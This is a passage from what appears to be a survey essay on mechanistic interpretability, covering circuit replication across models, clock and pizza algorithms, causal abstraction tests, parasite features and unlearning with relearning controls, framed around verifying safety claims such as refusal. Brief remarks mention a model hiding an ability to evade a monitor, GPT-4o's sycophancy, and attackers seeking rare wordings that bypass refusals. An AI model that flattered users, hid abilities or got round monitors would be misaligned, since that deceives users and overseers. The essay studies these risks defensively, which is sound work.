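Comparing models from different developers is a harder test, since they share neither weights nor training data. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, compared Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on a task the models must learn from the prompt. The prompt might give the label "bar" to a complaint about a restaurant and "foo" to a description of a pleasant evening, then ask for the label of a new sentence.

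In their account, "writer" heads in the middle layers store each example's class at the position of its label. "Reader" heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the matching label. A "gate" signal promotes this reading step when a label has occurred more than once, and "brake" heads suppress the most recent label.

Gao and Gao distinguish the parts that the architecture forces on any transformer doing the task from the parts that training determines. For example, readers can only match a class stored at a label through the signals that attention uses for matching. If a fourth model lacked a forced part, they would consider their account falsified. They expect models to differ in which heads they use, how many they use and which layers those heads are in, and they call these details each model's implementation. Llama's readers are in layers 14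 to 27 of 28, while Qwen's are in layers 21 to 29 of 36. When no label repeats, Llama still answers with a label on 67% of prompts and Qwen on 10%.

The main steps appeared in all three models, by a fairly lenient standard. A link counted as replicated if the same intervention had a reliable effect in the same direction, even if the effect was three times as large in one model as in another. Some links did not replicate. For example, part of the readers' output in Qwen and SmolLM3 passes through later attention heads before it affects the answer, but Gao and Gao found no such relay in Llama. They treat this as a difference in implementation, though one could equally call the relay an extra step. Whether the algorithm is "the same" depends on how finely one describes it, which is the philosophers' objection about grain.

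Agreement on the forced parts is also weak evidence that training leads models to the same algorithm, since the architecture allows few alternatives. The gate is a better test because a model can do the task without one. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on a version of the task where copying a matching label always helped, and none of the six runs developed a gate. They then changed the data so that copying helped only if a label had repeated, and all four runs that learned the task developed one. A change in training data can therefore add a step to the algorithm a model learns, even when the architecture stays the same.

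Model size mattered less. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a gate at every size. Some individual heads also kept their positions. The two 28-layer models shared their two strongest brakes, and the two 36-layer models shared their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes. Nobody knows why the positions match, but the match means a component-level claim can sometimes hold for a model of a different size.

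Models with the same parts could still behave differently. In one test the labels were real words but swapped, so that sentences about animals were labelled "food". The smallest model was about equally likely to follow the examples or the words' usual meanings (a difference in log-probability of −0.03), while the largest was more likely to follow the examples (a difference of 1.05). Both used the same steps, but the balance between the steps had changed. A safety check could fail in the same way if a larger model still detects a dangerous request but gives the result too little weight. An algorithmic claim meant to predict behaviour therefore has to specify how strong each step is.

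### Fine-tuning and out-of-date localizations

Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than pretraining does, so one would expect an earlier localization to last longer. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested this on prompts that list the contents of seven boxes and then ask what is in one of them. In Llama-7B, they found 72 attention heads that did the task as well as the full model when they mean-ablated all the others. They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

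| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, few weights trained | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights trained | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero, so the old list of heads was still useful. But when Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original heads. The old list was still nearly sufficient in these models, but it was no longer complete. A developer who used it to disable the ability would leave about a hundred of the 175 heads untouched.

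The algorithm changed less than the set of heads that carry it out. In all four models, the heads found the right object by tracking its position in the prompt, and the added heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Prakash and colleagues also took the outputs of the answer-fetching heads in the arithmetic models and copied them into the original Llama, which raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. The original and arithmetic models therefore represent these outputs in compatible ways, which is stronger evidence that they share this step than similar accuracy would be.

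Gao and Gao found a similar pattern when they carried 189 heads over from Qwen3-4B to its instruction-tuned version. With real words as labels, these heads alone preserved 79% of the model's tendency to follow the examples, compared with 100% in the original. With invented labels, they still did at least as well as the full model. So a localization can remain adequate for some inputs but not others after a model is tuned.

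These results are reassuring for ordinary fine-tuning, but they cover few tasks and models. Nobody had trained these models to hide the ability in question or perform it differently, as someone trying to evade a monitor might.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also give the same answers by different algorithms. The best-known example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and reported two main solutions. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle, which would put them 30° apart for modulo 12.

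The clock algorithm adds angles. To add 8 and 6, it adds 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, where 2 is. The pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between 8 and 6, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. The name comes from the way the possible midpoints divide the disc into slices, with a pair of opposite slices for each answer.

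For one circle modulo 12, the logits for a possible answer c are:

clock = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

pizza = |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

Both formulas favour the right answer, but the pizza's score also depends on how far apart the two inputs are. All of the following sums equal 2 modulo 12:

| Sum | Clock's logit for 2 | Pizza's logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
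| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 1 is also the centre, although 7 + 1 is 8, so the pizza algorithm can't tell these sums apart. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The clock network got every sum right with three circles.

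Zhong and colleagues could tell the complete networks apart by checking how much the correct answer's logit depended on the distance between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means that distance explains all the variation, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The pizza network's attention was fixed at equal weights, while the clock network could learn its own. At intermediate settings, small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks seemed to combine the two. About two thirds of the one-layer networks did not place the numbers in circles, and they left most of these solutions unexplained.

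### Are they really two algorithms?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The paper models this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same.

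They propose that networks do this approximately. Each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and several groups together single out the right one. If so, the number of different groupings (which they call frequencies) should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. They confirmed this in clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs. They compare the shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections that programmers can implement with different data structures.

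This argument is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found, because it describes the networks more coarsely. But the coarser description does not predict that a pizza network with one circle will fail on 10 + 4 and succeed on 7 + 7, a difference that could matter. A safety claim should use a description that keeps the differences between safe and unsafe failures, even if a more general description covers more networks.

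*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines the inputs to the MLP neurons in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. For each group of neurons they plotted, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and both networks showed the same filled disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers conclude that the textbook clock circuit does not occur naturally.

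If they are right, the standard example of two algorithms for one task rests partly on a misreading of the clock network. But a shared disc at this stage does not explain why the two networks' outputs depended so differently on the distance between the inputs, and the networks may still differ in later steps. A third type of network, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a different shape in four dimensions, so the architecture does affect the representation.

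Multiplication gives a less disputed case of a shared algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that transformers turn multiplication modulo a prime number into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which leaves the same remainder as 2 × 4, namely 1. The mechanism appeared in only about 80% of training runs, although the paper calls it universal, and the frequencies it used varied between runs. An auditor who assumed that a new run used this algorithm would be wrong about one time in five.

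### Which claims survive which changes?

Algorithmic claims generally last longer than component-level ones, but how long depends on the change:

| Change | Component-level claim | Algorithmic claim |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | Often fails: the leading agreement head changed in 7 of 11 models | The main IOI steps persisted |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The old heads mostly still work, but others join them | The steps persisted in box tracking |
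| A larger model of the same family | Usually needs a new search, though some Qwen3 heads kept their positions | The main steps persisted, but their strengths changed |
| Another model family | Needs a new search | The main steps persisted, but some links were missing |
| A different architecture or kind of training data | Needs a new search | Steps can appear, disappear or work differently |

Behavioural claims are harder to place in this table, because most of these researchers chose tasks their models could already do and then tracked the mechanism. Where behaviour did change, as with the swapped labels and the more accurate box tracking, the main steps stayed the same. A developer therefore can't infer from a stable algorithm that a refusal rate is unchanged.

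The evidence that algorithms stay the same when components change also comes mostly from tasks with short answers and few plausible solutions. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Refusing dangerous requests is probably such a task, since a model could respond to the topic, the user's intent or merely a suspicious phrase. A claim about the refusal algorithm would need to specify which of these the model uses, and after retraining, a developer would have to identify the components again and retest the claim.

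## Can claims about algorithms be tested?

To test a claim about a network's algorithm, a researcher needs a rule for when a pattern of activations counts as a particular intermediate result, such as the conclusion that a request is dangerous. Causal abstraction provides one. It treats the algorithm and the network as two systems of causes and effects, and requires that changing an intermediate result in the algorithm has the same consequences as the corresponding change in the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give the general theory, which also covers partial matches between the two.

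### Swapping an intermediate result

The framework needs an algorithm with named variables and a map τ that turns a state of the network into values for those variables. Each change i to the network also needs a counterpart ω(i) in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state a condition that amounts to this:

τ(network run with change i) = algorithm run with change ω(i)

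A researcher can change the network and then translate its state into the algorithm's variables, or translate first and then make the matching change in the algorithm. The condition holds if both orders always give the same values.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b and then adds c. The researcher picks a location in the network that might hold a + b, runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and saves the activations at that location. They then run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and overwrite the location with the saved activations. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 instead of the normal answer, 6.

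This is an interchange intervention, the same operation as activation patching except that the algorithm predicts the exact result. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction. The table compares two invented networks that both add perfectly. The tested location holds a + b in one network and b + c in the other.

| Base | Source | Prediction | Output if the location holds a + b | Output if it holds b + c |
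|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 12 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 0, 1) | 7 + 0 + 3 = 10 | 10 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| (5, 3, 1) | (2, 8, 1) | 2 + 8 + 1 = 11 | 11 | 5 + 8 + 1 = 14 |
| (2, 2, 5) | (6, 1, 4) | 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 | 12 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |

The first network has an IIA of 100% and the second 25%, although both give the same answer to every ordinary sum. They also give the same answer on the first pair, because a and c both increase by 3. The second network would match the prediction by coincidence on 6.7% of all pairs of inputs with digits from 0 to 9.

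In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues tested neural networks on difficult logical inferences between sentences. A model based on BERT, an early Google language model, got 88% right, and swapping its internal states between inputs had effects that partly matched the predictions of an algorithm from formal logic. A network that got 46% right showed no such match.

### Finding the variable in a trained network

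A trained network rarely stores a variable in a few dedicated neurons, so researchers usually have to learn where it is. The standard method, distributed alignment search, rotates the activation space to get new axes and swaps the values along some of them between pairs of inputs. It adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on other pairs.

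Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method on a version of GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned to add three numbers perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately, but by layer 11 they could locate only the complete sum. In between, no partial sum fitted every input, but the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the others, probably because the model has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not to the third.

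One hypothesis scored 100% at every layer, even the early ones, where the model had not yet added anything. Its only intermediate variable was the sum of all three numbers. If a swap carries over everything relevant about the source input, the network will give the source's answer, whatever algorithm it uses. A perfect score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis makes predictions that could easily have failed.

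An intermediate average score can also hide systematic failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are simple comparisons. The formula "(p or r) and (q or r)" always gives the same answer, so correct outputs can't show which one the model computes. At one location, the hypothesis that the activations held the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. Li and colleagues then sorted the inputs by whether swapping activations between them gave the predicted output, and found that the hypothesis held mainly when "p and q" was false. In those cases the answer equals r, so a location that holds only r appears to hold the answer. In a safety test, the inputs where the hypothesis fails could be the ones an attacker would use.

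### The objection from unrestricted maps

A rotation is a fairly simple map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a simple one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
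- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm. Suppose a network adds three digits without ever computing a + b. Each layer still has a different state for each input, so a complex enough map can act as a giant lookup table that labels every state with the right value of a + b. When the researcher swaps that value, the map can convert the result into whatever state makes the rest of the network give the predicted answer. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer.

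In experiments, Sutter and colleagues also got high scores from networks that can't do the task, which the fifth condition excludes. One task was to look at two pairs of objects and answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A small network with random, untrained weights reached an IIA of over 80% with the most complex map, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Another test used indirect object identification (IOI), with an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint before and after. An auditor who saw only that score would have concluded that an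 untrained network implemented an algorithm for a task it could not do.

The maps did not work for every algorithm. One algorithm for the matching task copied the first object into its intermediate variable, and its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to find the match. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

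Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that philosophers had met this problem before. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical system implements any computation. Later accounts added causal requirements to rule this out, but the theorem shows that the causal requirements of causal abstraction are not enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard also see a benefit in the result, because each map shows how to control the network through the algorithm's variables. This could help steer a model, but a safety claim is usually about what the model does when nobody intervenes.

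### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones such as rotations. When Sutter and colleagues did this on the IOI task, the scores roughly followed the largest model's progress during training and were nearly perfect only once training was complete. But they know of no principle for deciding how complex a map may be. Researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, so a linear search might miss a variable that a network uses. A more flexible search might find one that the network doesn't use.

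Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with the deliberately absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A model may have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls the verb, and a linear map can combine the two.

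In a made-up example, let the first number in a state record gender and the second control the verb, which is singular when that number is negative:

man = (−1, −0.5)

woman = (1, −0.5)

Both take a singular verb. The states differ by (2, 0). Suppose the map swaps only values along the diagonal between the two axes. The part of (2, 0) that lies along this diagonal is (1, 1), so a swap from "woman" into "man" gives:

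(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The second number is now positive and the verb becomes plural, as if gender controlled it. But gender affects the verb only when someone makes this swap.

The paper calls such a variable a parasite feature and reports finding the one for gender in Pythia-1B. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. The paper also proves that linear maps can find parasite features whenever the two directions separate the states clearly enough, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

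A second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by recording whether the units digits produce a carry. If so, swapping the "no carry" of 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed the swap test. Removing the two dimensions it used only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair might hide some of the damage. But they could also use the direction that separates carries from non-carries to change the sum by amounts other than 10, and a real carry can only change it by 10.

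This suggests that anyone testing an algorithmic claim should also check that the network's unaltered activations are already where the proposed algorithm requires. When the researchers located a variable that Pythia-1B does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, the activations for sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs. With the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

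Another option is to fix the map in advance instead of learning it. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) builds a smaller version of the network from some of its activations and uses the identity on those activations as the map. This prevents the map from performing the computation attributed to the algorithm, but it probably makes variables spread across many neurons harder to find.

### Predicting new inputs

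Restrictions on the map matter less if researchers test it on inputs that differ from the ones they used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low. A map that depends on particular names has probably memorized how to manipulate them. But the maps generalized to new examples of the same kind, so testing on a random held-out part of the data is not enough.

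How much further to test the claim depends on its purpose. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can say whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one. If the child does this by judging each pair and comparing the two judgements, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm that works only for shapes and faces would not explain a general ability.

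They also cite evidence that this approach can help with language models. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) located variables with linear maps and used them to predict whether models would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, a model has to say whether a price lies between two others, and the new version might give the prices in Turkish lira. The variables helped predict success on new versions where other methods could fail. For safety, this is better evidence than a high IIA, because it shows that people can use the claim to learn something new about the model's behaviour.

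A test still covers only some inputs and some swaps. *PLOT* (2026) treats a high IIA as evidence of a match on the pairs tested, not as proof of an exact abstraction. The score in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) is explicitly an average over a chosen distribution of inputs and interventions, so changing the distribution can change the score even if the network stays the same.

### Comparing implementations

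Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without specifying what that algorithm is. They call this interpretive equivalence, and define two algorithmic explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such network, so Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task. In principle, these changes leave the algorithm alone. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If two models use the same algorithm, a model should be about as similar to the other model as to its own variant. In each of n rounds, they make one comparison starting from each model, and s counts how often a model is at least as close to its own variant.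 The score is:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Suppose there are 10 rounds, which give 20 comparisons. If the models' own variants are closer 11 times, the score is 1 − |1.1 − 1| = 0.9, which suggests that the models use the same algorithm. If they are closer 19 times, the score is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also gave some indication of how different the algorithms were.

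On the IOI task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier evidence that Pythia models share a mechanism that differs from GPT-2's. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. Two of the Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high with a GPT-2 model, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

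If the method proves reliable, a developer could analyse a small model in place of a larger one, or check whether retraining has changed an algorithm. A good score wouldn't show that the algorithm is safe, since two models could share a dangerous shortcut. To use the method, researchers also need to know which components lie outside the circuit, but they can find many different circuits for one task. If they mistake a component of the circuit for an irrelevant one, their variants may no longer use the original algorithm.

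### What each kind of evidence supports

The evidence in these tests comes from observing a network, intervening on it, or reasoning about what would have happened on one particular run. Joshi and colleagues apply a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence of one kind doesn't by itself justify claims of the next. They illustrate it with refusal:

| Evidence | Example | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
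|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Activations at one layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | The model computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often it refuses | Changing them affects refusal in the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

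A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. It can show that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses that information. Geiger and colleagues describe a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. A probe could therefore find a "dangerous request" signal in a model even if the signal doesn't affect the model's output.

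Interchange interventions provide the second kind, and IIA is an average over many of them. They rule out a signal with no causal role, but several explanations can remain. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two pieces of iron that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. The difference appears only when someone brings a magnet near. Similarly, two algorithms can give the same result for every swap a researcher has tried, as the two XOR algorithms did in the small network that Méloux and colleagues studied.

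Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for some claims about networks. A researcher can rerun a frozen model on the same prompt, change one activation and see whether it refuses, which nobody can do with a person or an economy. It is harder to establish what the model would have done if it had recognized the request as dangerous, because the researcher has to know which change to the activations corresponds to recognizing danger. If the researcher gets that wrong, the conclusion about the counterfactual is unreliable.

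### Behavioural claims and untested inputs

Testing a claim about a model's behaviour doesn't require mapping an algorithm onto the network's internals. For example, once people agree on what counts as a refusal, they can check from inputs and outputs whether a model refuses certain requests, without access to its weights. A researcher's choice of rotation or layer can't make the model appear to refuse a request it answered.

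However, the claim covers only the stated inputs. If a model refuses all of 5,000 requests drawn at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on less than about 0.06% of requests from that source. An attacker doesn't choose requests at random, though, and may find a rare wording that works. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, and often can't define the full task. Success on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has the general ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

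Behavioural tests have nevertheless been more useful in practice so far. Christopher Potts, who worked on early applications of causal abstraction to neural networks and still works on the method, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people found and fixed the problem without identifying any circuit. But Potts expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial, so he would invest in interpretability.

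### The components in the test

An algorithmic claim can cover untested inputs, but only evidence about particular components can support it for those inputs. The claim is that some part of the network holds the intermediate result, and every interchange intervention acts on a particular part, at a particular layer and text position, usually along particular directions.

A researcher could test the earlier claim that a chat model recognizes nerve-agent requests in any wording and refuses on that basis. They would first use plainly worded English requests to look for a linear direction that distinguishes nerve-agent requests from harmless ones. Swapping its value from a nerve-agent request into a harmless one should make the model refuse, and the reverse swap should make it comply. The researcher would then repeat the swaps, using the same direction, on other languages, coded wordings and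 role-play. They would also check that the model's unaltered states already lie on the correct side of the boundary, to rule out a parasite feature.

If the swaps work in English but fail on coded requests, either the claim is too broad or the model represents those requests somewhere else. The model's ordinary outputs can help decide between these explanations. If it answers the coded requests, it doesn't apply the rule to them, so the claim is too broad. If it refuses them, the researcher has to search other components before concluding that it uses a different algorithm.

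## Does removing components remove a capability?

If a model needs certain components for a capability, deleting them should delete the capability. Developers would like to remove, for example, knowledge that helps people make weapons or private data that a model has memorized. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Some unlearning methods prune components by setting their weights to zero. Most train the model further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers, and some of these change only the components that seem responsible.

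Pruning components can leave much of a capability in place. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine unlearning methods on models that take both images and text. One method, MANU, finds and prunes the components associated with the target knowledge. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this lowered accuracy on one kind of picture question about the targets from 89% to 50%. It also lowered accuracy on similar questions about things the model was supposed to remember, from 87% to 76%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy fell from 75% to 60% and from 72% to 64%, respectively. MANU ranked fifth of the nine methods on one model and sixth on the other.

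A bigger drop would not prove that the capability was gone, because the answers may come back when someone trains the model further, which researchers call relearning. This is a practical risk, since anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Relearning also helps researchers measure what an edit achieved.

### Release, relocation and fresh learning

Removed knowledge can return in three ways:

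- Release: the edit left the responsible components intact and only blocked their effect. Further training weakens the block.
- Relocation: the edit disabled the responsible components, and other components take over their function during further training.
- Fresh learning: nothing useful remained, and the model learns the capability from the new data as if for the first time.

Only relocation is direct evidence of multiple realization. In a release, the mechanism that originally produced the capability was still present. Fresh learning shows that the network can still learn, which is true of almost any network. All three change the weights, whereas self-repair after an ablation does not.

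How a capability could return after an edit also depends on what the edit removed. Training on labelled examples can rebuild a skill in any components that have room for it. But a model can't learn an arbitrary fact, such as a particular stranger's birthday, by training on other people's birthdays. If the model recovers that birthday after training on data that didn't contain it, some part of the network must still have held it after the edit.

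### The retrained-model control

To measure fresh learning, researchers can train a second model from scratch without the data in question, then give both models the same further training. The second model never had the knowledge, so whatever it gains must come from the new data or from what it can infer. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, call the unlearned model's extra gain leakage:

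leakage = (unlearned model's score after further training − its score before) − (retrained model's score after − its score before)

If the unlearned model's score on the forgotten facts rises from 5% to 45%, while the retrained model's rises from 5% to 15%, the leakage is 30 points. The other 10 points aren't evidence that unlearning failed, because the retrained model gained as much without ever having seen the facts.

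Fazel and colleagues applied this to knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. These embeddings store each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and use the lists to rank possible facts, such as who was born where. One recent unlearning method made the forgotten facts rank nearly as low as they did in the retrained model. But after ordinary training on other facts, the model regained about as much as the method had removed, even after subtracting the control's gain.

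They traced this to the numbers that facts about the same entity share. Making a model forget where someone was born changes that person's numbers, which also lowers the probability the model gives to other true facts about them. Further training repairs those facts by moving the numbers back, which also restores the birthplace. This is a release, since the same numbers encode the fact before and after. Fazel and colleagues designed a method that accounts for this repair, and it reduced leakage by roughly 50 to 80% compared with the strongest existing method.

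The control can also give the opposite result. *UNO* (2025) reports that, among image-generating models, every unlearned model regained less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did with handwritten digits, but more with photographs of celebrities. If a model is harder to teach than one that never had the knowledge, the edit probably did more than remove the knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an update moves the weights so far that it wrecks the model. Such a model looks robustly unlearned if the measure is based only on how far the weights have moved.

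The control can miss retained knowledge if the questions use only the wordings from training. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that matched a retrained one on those wordings. On new paraphrases of the same facts, their loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned the facts. This corresponds to about 17 times the probability, so the models retained a good deal of information about the facts.

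How quickly a behaviour returns is another clue to whether the capability was removed. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, gave models safety training, weakened its effect by training them on other data, and then repeated the safety training. The models regained the safe behaviour faster than they had first learned it, so the earlier training had left a trace that was no longer visible in their outputs.

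These comparisons can't distinguish release from relocation, because in both cases the model retains something a fresh model lacks. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at which components carry the knowledge before and after.

### Pruning half the neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) made an early attempt to remove a capability by removing neurons. They fine-tuned three small language models to label the names of people, places and organizations in a text. They then ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to location names and to other words, removed the top half, and trained the models on the labelling task again. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every name and makes no false identifications.

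| Model | Neurons pruned | F1 before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Most responsive to locations | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Most responsive to locations | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT's recovery shows that a network can do this task without the pruned neurons, given more training, but not that the old knowledge survived the pruning. The retraining used the task's own labels, and the original model had needed only three epochs to learn the task, so new learning could explain most of the recovery. DistilGPT2 ended up better than it had been before the pruning, so it was still learning from the labels. A suitable control would have been to prune a model that had never learned the task and give it the same retraining.

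The comparison with random pruning also raises doubts about the choice of neurons. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did much more damage than removing the half most responsive to locations, so the latter cannot have been the neurons the task needed most. The randomly pruned model therefore had more performance to regain, which could explain why it recovered more slowly, though Lo and colleagues take the faster recovery after concept pruning as a sign of a distinct process. They report no random comparison for DistilBERT, so it is unclear how much of its collapse came from losing those particular neurons rather than from losing half the network.

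Lo and colleagues concluded that the concept had moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to locations fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. But in GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 1% to 11%. The DistilGPT2 results are also inconsistent, because the unpruned model's last layer has 26% of these neurons in the concept-pruning results and 7% in the random-pruning results, although both describe the same kind of model. The figures for the other layers suggest that one set of results has its "before" and "after" columns swapped. If so, random pruning caused almost the same shift as concept pruning.

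Individual neurons took on new roles after retraining. One in layer 5 of DistilBERT, which had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", also came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Neurons that acquired the concept tended to have represented a related one before, though Lo and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. We would expect such changes if the capability had moved to other neurons, but also if the network had learned the task afresh, because it would have to use the neurons that remained.

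### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Pruning relies on researchers finding the right components. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests causal tracing, a popular way of finding them. Causal tracing is activation patching with random noise in place of a second prompt. For example, adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer's original activations brings "Seattle" back, that layer is supposed to be where the model stores the fact.

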